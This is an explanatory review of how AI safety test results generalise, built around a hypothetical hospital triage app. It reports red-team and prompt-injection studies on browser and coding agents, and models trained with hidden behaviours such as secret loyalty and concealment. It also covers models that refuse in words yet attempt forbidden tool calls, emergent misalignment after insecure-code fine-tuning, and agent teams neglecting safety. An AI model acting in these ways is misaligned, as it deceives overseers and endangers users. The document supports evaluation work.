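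Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is correct for 520 prompts and failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, but it is less surprising than it sounds. The worse model should fail about five times and the better one two or three times, so even a single failure favours the better model. The argument applies where some failures are tolerable. But if the hospital would reject any app that tells a patient with a recognisable heart attack to rest, one confirmed case is enough to reject it, however it handled the other 519 messages.

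How small the ratio Λ needs to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start even, Λ has to fall to 0.01. Kaur calculates that reaching 0.01 takes 915 clean prompts when distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and 92,097 when both rates are a hundred times smaller. No realistic list of fixed prompts is long enough for very rare and catastrophic failures, so developers need a more discriminating method or a different kind of evidence.

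### Trying the red team on a known fault

Testers can't measure q₁ on the app under test, because they don't know whether the app has the fault. To tell a safe app from a weak red team, they need a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the fault.

The hospital could make a faulty copy of its model by fine-tuning it on messages in which someone has changed the grade for unusual heart attacks from "call an ambulance" to "see a doctor this week". It would then give red teams the faulty copy and a carefully checked one without telling them which is which. Suppose they report the fault in eight of ten campaigns against the faulty copy and in one of ten against the other. If a campaign against the real app then finds nothing, the ratio is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, which lowers the chance of a fault from 50% to 18%. This figure is rough because there are so few campaigns, and eight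 successes in ten are compatible with a true q₁ anywhere from 44% to 97%.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built reference models on a larger scale, training 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and to avoid confessing it. An automated investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. It named the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool, so even with that tool it missed the fault in 42% of runs. A red team that has never tried its methods on such models may have a similar miss rate without knowing it.

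These percentages estimate only q₁. With ten guesses per run, the investigator could raise many false alarms, and measuring the false alarm rate, q₀, would require running it on healthy models too. The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. Using ordinary chat, the investigator found a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. A fault that is hard to find once will probably be hard to find again, so we can't assume that each repeated run against one model has the average chance of success.

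A reference model must therefore have the kind of fault the hospital is worried about. Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour. The best tool helped a great deal with models trained on documents describing the behaviour, and much less with models trained on conversations that displayed it. A fault that arises by accident may be harder to find than one planted in either way. If the real model detects that it is being tested and behaves better, a q₁ measured on the reference model will be too high.

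### Prompts that come in families

The bound of 0.57% assumes 520 independent messages. Test writers often start with a few ideas and write many versions of each. Suppose the hospital's 520 messages fall into 26 families of 20, and one family is 20 descriptions of a heart attack felt mainly in the jaw. If the app handles one of them correctly, it will probably handle most of the others correctly, so the twentieth adds less information than a message about a new problem.

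The usual correction is the design effect. For families of average size m, in which the results have a correlation ρ, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. Dividing 520 by 2.9 gives an effective sample of about 179, which raises the bound to about 1.7%, about three times the original figure.

Kaur warns that this is only a rule of thumb, because the design effect corrects the variance of an average and wasn't meant for this formula. A more principled method is a beta-binomial model, which draws each family's failure rate from a Beta distribution and calculates the chance that all 26 families pass. With the same numbers, the bound is about 1.1%, so the rule of thumb is too pessimistic here. But 1.1% still allows nearly twice as many harmful answers as the hospital's first bound.

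If every message passes, the testers can't estimate ρ from the test, because they can't see whether failures would have come in clusters. They would have to estimate it from an earlier version of the app that did fail sometimes, or assume the worst case, in which the messages in a family always pass or fail together. In that case the hospital has only 26 independent trials, and the bound is 11%.

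Sampling several answers to each prompt creates the same problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt but counted prompts. The result gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts that can lead to a harmful response. But users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't give enough detail to calculate the share of sampled responses that were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half of them were.

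### From test messages to real patients

These bounds apply only to messages like the ones in the test. Kaur shows with a simple construction that a clean test places no limit on failures on other kinds of messages. Suppose the app fails on every message about a baby and on no others. The hospital's 520 messages are all about adults, so they all pass, and the bound of 0.57% for messages about adults is correct. If a children's clinic then adopts the app, the app will fail almost every time. Testing another 50,000 messages about adults would make the bound much tighter but wouldn't help the clinic.

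To carry a bound over to a new setting, someone has to make an assumption about how the test cases relate to the real ones. For example, the hospital might assume that no kind of message is more than five times as common among its patients as it was in the test, and that the app treats each kind alike in both places. In general, if the largest such ratio is c, then:

failure rate in use ≤ c × failure rate in the test

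With c = 5, the bound rises from 0.57% to 2.9%. If patients send a kind of message that the test left out, c has no upper limit and the test gives no bound. The hospital can defend its value of c only by studying its patients, for instance by comparing their ages, languages and complaints with those in the test.

Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, to measure how far the benchmarks are from ordinary use. By two measures of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the users' queries, with scores of about 0.18 and 0.06. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the queries, so using both doesn't reliably bring a tester closer to real use.

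This confirms that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary conversations, which they were never meant to do. Harmful requests in any collection will resemble each other more than they resemble questions about recipes and homework. A developer worried about attackers needs to know how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks, and Kaur couldn't measure that because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist. Similar wording is also an imperfect guide to similar behaviour. For example, "my chest hurts when I press on it" and "my chest hurts when I climb stairs" share most of their words but call for very different advice.

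Few test designers have directly checked how their results relate to real use. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, found that their results had not been validated against data on real incidents. Industry participants in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), an interview study of safety benchmark developers, said they relied instead on internal red teaming, user logs and user feedback. That is reasonable for a company with millions of users, but outsiders can't inspect the logs.

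### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has used such logs to test whether a developer can predict failure rates before a release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model counted the bad replies in 20 categories, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the same grader counted bad replies in real conversations with the new model.

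Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast could achieve a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. Predicting whether each rate would rise or fall is harder. Where the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half, predictions from replayed conversations got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54%, little better than chance, for predictions from prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before.

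For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, but worse in most of those that barely changed. In one category, the researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of that error to differences between the test software and the live product, which they should be able to reduce.

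Outsiders can try the same thing with public conversations. Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better. Predictions this accurate give an independent auditor a useful start, but they are too weak to settle a close decision.

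The hospital is in a better position than most outsiders because it has several thousand old messages that nurses have graded, and it can replay them through every new version of the app. But patients wrote those messages to a nurse, and they may write differently to an app that answers immediately. Replaying old messages also can't show how the app will handle a new kind of use, such as questions about a photograph of a rash, and it is likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a million replayed conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million.

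### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

A message that gets safe answers in testing may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The same message might get good advice 9,999 times and dangerous advice once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a message produces a particular bad behaviour its elicitation probability. A tester with access to the model's word probabilities can calculate this chance for one exact harmful sentence without the model having to produce it.

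Their method uses the most dangerous messages in a small test to forecast the most dangerous message in a much larger number. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the tiny probabilities. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

log(share of messages that score above ψ) = a × ψ + b

Extending the line gives the score that only one message in 100,000 should exceed, and converting that score back gives a probability. Extreme value theory justifies this extrapolation. Engineers use the same branch of statistics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

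Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 messages. One in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain dangerous reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. From the first point to the second, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. A straight line means it falls by another third each time the number of messages grows tenfold, to 6.1 and then to 4.1. The worst of 100,000 messages should therefore produce the dangerous reply about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for the worst message in the test.

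Jones and colleagues tried this on four Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were off by much more than that. A developer can use these forecasts as a warning that a problem is likely to appear at scale, but not as proof that it won't.

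Most of these forecasts concerned one fixed sentence, while a real harmful answer can take countless forms. Counting all of them by repeated sampling is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the cost with importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make a less safe version, sampled answers from that version, and gave each harmful answer x a weight to correct for the alteration:

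estimated chance of harm = average of [harmful(x) × P_original(x) / P_altered(x)]

Here harmful(x) is 1 if a judge considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain answer, that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000. With 500 samples, the team could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

Their results also show that one good answer proves little about a particular request. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, at least one answer was harmful for 74.0% of them. Harmless-looking changes of wording mattered too. For one request to make someone feel inferior, a paraphrase raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in seven million to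 one in 700. A hospital that wants to know its average failure rate should therefore spread its tests across many different messages. If it wants to know whether one critical message is safe, it has to send that message many times. Importance sampling could reduce the number of answers needed, but only if the hospital has access to the model's weights.

Jones and colleagues assume that test messages and real ones come from the same population, and acknowledge that they didn't test what happens otherwise. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that forecasts can be wrong even when the population doesn't change. They used real WildChat messages marked as toxic to forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error,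 they used 250 messages to forecast the highest chance among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

They give two reasons for this. The highest scores may follow a curve, so that the risk rises faster than a straight line would. Or the larger set may contain a rare and dangerous kind of message that is missing from the small one. If one patient in 5,000 describes a tight chest with an idiom that the app mistakes for sadness, a test of 1,000 messages will probably include no such patient. The ten highest scores will then all come from other kinds of message, so no line drawn through them can account for the missing kind.

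Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst cases follow the line more closely. On the toxic messages, this cut the squared error of the forecasts to about a third while barely changing the model. But the training needs examples of the rare kinds too, so somebody still has to know they exist. The hospital can ask its interpreters and nurses for such cases. If it adds them to the test, it has to weight the results by how common each kind really is, because 50 rare idioms would make the test unrepresentative of an ordinary week at the hospital.

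## Whether safe behaviour carries over to new tasks, tools and domains

By next winter, the hospital's developers may have rewritten the app's instructions, let it book appointments and fine-tuned it again on newer messages. The app will probably still be able to judge urgency, but it may no longer behave safely, because a model's abilities can carry over to a new situation even when its restraint doesn't.

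A language model gets most of its abilities from a huge and varied body of text, so it can often do a familiar task in an unfamiliar form. Its safe behaviour comes largely from safety training, a later and much smaller stage in which developers teach it to refuse harmful requests and avoid dangerous answers. If most of the examples in that stage are chat conversations, the model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry out the same request when it comes as a file to process or as one step of a longer task. Similarly, a model might have learned to add "call an ambulance if it gets worse" to its chat replies about chest pain. In an app that accepts only one of four urgency levels, the model can't add that sentence, and it may never have learned to express the same caution by choosing a higher level.

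### Safety tests with a different task

Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, took the prompts from four benchmarks of toxic or harmful output and gave five models a new task. Instead of answering or continuing each prompt, the models had to summarise it. For each model, the team compared the prompts on which the verdict changed:

paired odds ratio = prompts with harmful output only in the original task / prompts with harmful output only in the summary

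A ratio of 1 means that as many prompts became harmless as became harmful. On DoNotAnswer, a set of harmful questions, and on the hateful sentences in the ToxiGen benchmark, the ratio was between 0.01 and 0.18 for every model. Even at 0.18, five or six prompts became harmful for each one that became harmless.

Some of this probably comes from the scoring. DoNotAnswer counts refusals, and a model that neutrally summarises a harmful question hasn't refused. An accurate summary of a hateful sentence will also contain hateful content, which a moderator may well need to read. On HarmBench, where the scoring program checks whether the output carries out the harmful request, two models scored much safer when summarising and the other three barely changed. The study is therefore good evidence that a safety score applies only to the task it was measured on, but weaker evidence that summarising makes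 models dangerous.

The team also had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts for finance, sports, social media and chemical engineering. The benchmarks then mostly detected less harm. Gugg and colleagues think this is because the scoring programs miss abuse in specialist language. But the benchmarks would also detect less harm if the rewriting had made the prompts milder, and a model that compared the new prompts with the originals gave them average quality scores of only 3.5 to 4.5 out of 5. The five models tested, which include GPT-3.5, are also old. Still, the hospital should check the program that judges its app as well as the app itself. A program that flags "stay home and rest" as dangerous advice for a heart attack may miss "conservative management is appropriate", which can mean the same thing.

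### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model connected to tools can do harm without writing anything harmful. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes tests of six leading models in six regulated fields. Models sometimes refused a harmful request in their written reply but still attempted the forbidden tool call (a command that makes other software act). This happened 219 times even when the instructions stressed safety. Rewording the instructions changed the safety of tool calls by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Software that supervised the tools reduced information leaks, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without it.

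If a hospital gives its app access to patient records, the app could refuse to tell a user about a neighbour's illness but still retrieve the neighbour's file. A tester who read only the reply would mark this as a pass. When an app can use tools, testers therefore have to check the log of its actions as well as its replies.

### Strong in the browser, weak in a coding job

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) gives the sharpest contrast between two uses of the same models. Saban had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 complete multi-step tasks on mock websites, such as a staff portal and an email service, and planted instructions on the pages to divert them. The instructions were written by hand from descriptions of published attacks. None succeeded in 140 episodes, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at 2.6%. This count excludes a faulty banking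 task on which two attacks had appeared to work.

The resistance didn't depend on careful instructions. Sonnet 4.6 ignored the attacks even when its instructions told it to follow any notices on the page, so it must have learned this in training. Cartagena and Teixeira found the opposite for forbidden tool calls, where the wording of the instructions mattered a great deal.

Saban then used the same two models as coding agents and gave them instruction files that contained a harmful step among ordinary ones. Of the three types of file tested on Sonnet 4.6, one worked in all 40 trials and the other two failed in all 80 of theirs. GPT-5.4 had a broader weakness, with 227 successful attacks in 340 trials across six types. The most successful of these types worked in 79 of 100 trials.

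Saban's explanation is that safety training is "domain-conditioned". Researchers have published many tests of attacks on browser agents, so developers have trained their models hard against those attacks, while attacks through coding files have received less attention. In Anthropic's own browser tests, the attack success rate fell from 49.36% on Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% on Sonnet 4.6, which fits this explanation. It is plausible, but Saban couldn't inspect the training data.

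Saban also treats the setting as the only difference between the browser and coding runs, but the attacks had different texts and goals. A detection program scored the browser runs, while a language model judged the coding runs. Most importantly, a web page has no authority over a browser agent, whereas a coding agent is supposed to follow its instruction files. Those files normally contain good instructions, which makes a bad one harder to resist.

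The browser result of 2.6% is too optimistic because many episodes reused the same tasks and so weren't fully independent. Published attacks have succeeded 42% to 98% of the time, mostly on older models and often using program-optimised text that the researchers never released. Saban's handwritten versions may be weaker. An inexpensive automated attacker also failed in all 100 attempts, but it had only five tries per case. In a separate test with malicious text in a page's content, the agents started to comply in 5 of 20 episodes. Both models have since had several successors, so the exact rates are out of date. The results still give the hospital reason to ask a vendor that says its model resists hidden instructions where it hid them in testing.

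### Safety that did carry over to new tools

In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) report much more encouraging results. They studied attacks that split a harmful job into requests that look innocent. A model that would refuse the whole job may agree to each part. For example, a user might ask the hospital's agent to list Tuesday's patients, then to put the list in a message, then to send the message to an outside address.

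The team added a small component to three open models. Before every action, the component condenses the whole conversation into a few lists of numbers, which the model receives along with the text. To train the component, the team stated each harmful goal openly to the same model and collected its safe responses. The component then learned to produce those responses when the goal was spread over several requests.

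Training used 55 tasks involving files. The team then tested the models on 295 tasks in eight other settings, including databases, an online shop and a discussion forum. Attacks succeeded 41.0% to 63.4% of the time without the component, depending on the model, and 0.0% to 6.8% of the time with it. The models also completed 50 harmless tasks, a small sample, without any unnecessary refusals.

The protection carried over much less well to a different kind of attack. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, the attack success rate fell only from 20.7% to 13.1% for one model, 17.1% to 11.8% for another and 4.1% to 3.5% for the third. The component had learned to recognise a harmful plan split into pieces, with almost any tool, but this helped little against attacks that didn't involve such a plan.

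This suggests that a new kind of attack may matter more than a new tool. Saban changed both at once, so that study can't separate their effects. A good test would hide the same text in a web page and in a coding file. Dai and colleagues' evidence is also narrow, because the models were small and all eight new settings came from the same benchmark as the training tasks. Their result shows that safety can transfer between tools when somebody trains for it, but it doesn't show that a commercial model's ordinary safety training transfers.

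### Several agents instead of one

Developers increasingly divide a job among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

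No program could do both. If it treats k of the 100 test patients, then:

average cost = $500 + $35 × k

The budget allows 14 treatments, but 28 of the patients had sepsis, so a program that stays within the budget misses at least half of them. A program that catches 27 costs at least $1,445 per patient. The score therefore shows which goal the agents put first.

Each team had a manager, who split the work into eight parts, and eight coders, who couldn't talk to one another. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on safety than a single agent. The second task was to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation.

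| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12–17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12–17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 5 | 12–17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 | 12–17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A good result for a single agent, or for a team on another task, therefore doesn't predict how a team will behave.

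The main cause on the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Coders finished their own parts without running the whole program, or noticed that it missed patients and treated that as someone else's problem. The average gap shrank from 24 points to 4 once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The model that read the transcripts for this analysis had to quote evidence, but it knew how each run had ended, which may have exaggerated the link between these behaviours and the outcome. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

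Neither a group chat nor reviews by other agents reliably helped. The best remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This closed most of the gap, although teams of Opus 4.6 agents remained 8 points behind on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and only on tasks with conflicting goals, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. If the hospital uses one agent to question patients, another to search the guidelines and a third to choose the urgency level, it should give one of them responsibility for the final advice and test the three together.

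### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can weaken safety training because it changes the weights that store it. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on even harmless examples can make a model refuse less often, a finding that Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*.

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples of one task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a small set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. One answer suggested hiring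 a killer to a user who was tired of her husband. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%, and other researchers got up to 40% by training models on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports.

The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It didn't occur when the code was secure, or when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason such as teaching. They therefore suspect that the model learns the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content. The effect was stronger when a question resembled the training examples in format, so a test in ordinary prose may underestimate the misalignment.

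Models with this problem usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a tester who repeated only the refusal test after fine-tuning could miss the change. The main test had just eight questions, and Betley and colleagues acknowledge that it may not predict harm in practice.

A few old messages that the hospital's nurses graded wrongly are unlikely to cause this effect. In one follow-up study, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before it appeared. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 harmful training sets, with one run for each combination, and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They found almost no effect when they trained models on the same prompts with good answers. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in very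 different ways, so a single misalignment score isn't enough for a retest.

Checking the training data isn't enough either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, even though a person reading the sequences would have seen nothing wrong. The hospital should remember this if it ever adds patient messages written by another model to its training data.

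### Medical, legal and financial versions

Fine-tuning for ordinary purposes seems to do less damage, but the amount varies. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained three small models on medical, legal or financial material and sent each version 200 harmful requests. TinyLlama had refused none of them even before the training. For the other two models, the share of requests they didn't refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest increase was in a medical version of Google's Gemma-2, from 1.5% to 11.8%. That version also did worse than the original on a test of common misconceptions, while the legal and financial versions of Llama 3.2 did slightly better than the original Llama 3.2.

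An earlier version of the paper reported that the legal Llama failed to refuse 70.2% of harmful requests, but the true figure was 10.2%. The scoring program looked for phrases such as "I can't" and didn't recognise them when the model used curly apostrophes. Fine-tuning often changes a model's style, so a scoring method that worked on the original can fail on the new version.

Paramkusham also tried three ways to protect safety during training, but none of them made the two models that had refused at first less likely to fail to refuse. Mixing in conversations from a public safety dataset raised the failure rate by an average of 9.6 points, probably because most of those conversations showed helpful answers instead of refusals. Three financial versions of Gemma-2, trained with the same settings except for the random starting point, failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of the requests. A developer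 can therefore learn little about one version's safety by testing another, even if both were trained the same way.

### Repairing a model without retraining it

Chhabra and colleagues tried to restore refusals by editing the weights directly. They first measured the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and calculated a "refusal direction":

r = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests

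They took r from the original model and altered one layer of the fine-tuned model so that its output shifts along r. The shift is large when a request activates the layer as harmful requests do, and close to zero otherwise. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on five publicly available fine-tuned models. The general requests came from the AdvBench collection, and the specialist ones concerned each model's own field.

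| Fine-tuned model | General requests | Specialist requests | Specialist requests after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 0.0% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama-2, legal | 0.0% | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama-2, financial | 0.0% | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemma-2, medical | 1.0% | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma-2, financial | 21.0% | 71.8% | 7.0% |

The first two columns matter most for testers. The medical Llama-2 had a perfect record on general requests but answered more than a quarter of the harmful medical ones. The comparison doesn't show how much of this weakness came from fine-tuning, because all five models had already been fine-tuned.

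The repair worked well on most of these models and hardly changed how often they refused harmless requests. But the financial Gemma-2 model scored five points lower on a reading test, and one strong attack still succeeded 43% of the time on the repaired legal model, compared with 66% before the repair. Both families of models are old, and the researchers expect attackers who adapt to the repair could get around it. Domingues and colleagues also cite evidence that some remedies for emergent misalignment only hide it, so a model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves in contexts that trigger the problem. Repaired models therefore need the same tests as newly fine-tuned ones.

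This repair would be of limited use to the hospital. It makes a model refuse harmful requests more often, but a patient with chest pain hasn't made a harmful request, and a refusal could be as dangerous as bad advice.

### What to repeat after each change

No single retest covers every kind of change. The evidence supports roughly this division of work:

| What changed | What the tester should repeat |
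|---|---|
| Instructions | Safety cases with the exact new wording, checking actions as well as replies |
| Tools | Harmful requests that use each new tool, split requests, and hidden instructions in everything the tool lets the model read |
| Language | All safety cases, in words that native speakers would use, and a check of the judge in that language |
| Weights | General and specialist refusals, harmless open questions, accuracy and the scoring method, for every new version |
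| Number of agents | The complete job, with the whole team, compared with a single agent on the same cases |

The advice on language rests on Gaikwad's small experiment with translated requests.

Changes can also interact. Cartagena and Teixeira found that the effect of an instruction depended on the model, so new instructions that were safe with the old weights may not be safe with the new ones. If the hospital changes its instructions, tools and weights together, it has to test the final combination, even if each change passed testing on its own.

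Running the old and new versions on the same messages can keep the cost down, because nurses then need to grade only the cases where their outputs differ. Suppose the new version does worse on 12 messages and better on 3. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The nurses should then read the 12 messages for a common cause, because even one of them could describe a heart attack that the old version recognised and the new one missed.

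## How test results held up in medicine, biology and real use

Grading an app's replies to stored messages shows whether it answers them correctly, but not whether a frightened patient would mention the important symptom or follow the advice. Researchers have checked some of these further steps by testing general models with members of the public, on laboratory data and on voters' questions. The results were often worse than earlier tests had suggested, for reasons that differed by field.

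### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment very close to the hospital's plan. Three doctors wrote ten short cases and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The team then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient, choose a level of care and name the conditions behind their choice.

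The team randomly gave each person GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web) or no model. People with no model, the control group, could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The team also gave the full text of the cases directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients.

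| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People without a model | under half | about the same as with a model |
| Simulated patients with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People using a chatbot were no better than the control group at judging how urgent a case was, and worse at working out what might be wrong. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the case was, which is more dangerous for a hospital than overestimating it.

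In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the team read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, well below their score when they were given the whole case.

People then had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a bleed on the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

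The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. The question about the level of care allowed only one choice, so the comparison is fairer. The gap on that question was about 12 points or a little more, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance.

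Even with every fact supplied and no patient involved, the models chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases. They nearly always identified what the illness might be, but were much less accurate at judging its urgency.

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions as the ten cases, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did on the cases when using the same models. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching case right.

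The simulated patients were a poor substitute too. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did, whereas real people varied much more. When simulated patients did 10 points better on a case, real people did only two or three points better on average. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. Simulation has worked better for robots, where a video model correctly ranked which changes to a scene would harm performance most, but that task didn't involve people who might forget to mention symptoms such as chest pain.

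All three models date from 2024 and are several generations old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people using them would do better. Newer models could plausibly help by asking better questions, since missing information was much of the problem. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone in real pain may write quite differently.

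The hospital's app avoids one of these problems by giving a single urgency level instead of several diagnoses to choose from. Patients may still send incomplete messages or ignore the advice. The hospital should therefore test the app on real people before release, using invented cases so that nobody is harmed, and record both what they decide to do and what the app replies.

### Users who know what to ask

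*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a smaller randomised trial, had a much more favourable result. In the trial, 34 students worked through cases with a model's help and 34 without. The students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right, compared with none of the others.

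The students could recognise which findings mattered and judge whether a suggestion fitted those findings. They also had more to gain, because few students know much about rare diseases, whereas Bean and colleagues used common conditions that people could look up. Medical training doesn't guarantee that a model will help, though. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians with a model did only slightly better than physicians without one, and both did worse than the model alone.

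Neither experiment shows what happens to real patients. To find out, the hospital could borrow the design of *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. The researchers randomly assigned clinical officers, who lead most consultations there, to work with or without a model, and enrolled the patients they saw, including children. The hospital has no clinician in the conversation, so it would have to randomise patients instead. Half could use the app while a nurse checked every reply, and half could phone a nurse as they do now.

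### Cell biology and the power of a simple baseline

Biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. Single-cell foundation models learn from huge collections of these measurements, and their makers hope that one model will serve for many tasks, such as identifying cell types or predicting what happens when a gene is switched off. These models were tested without patients or doctors, so their failures can't come from a badly worded question.

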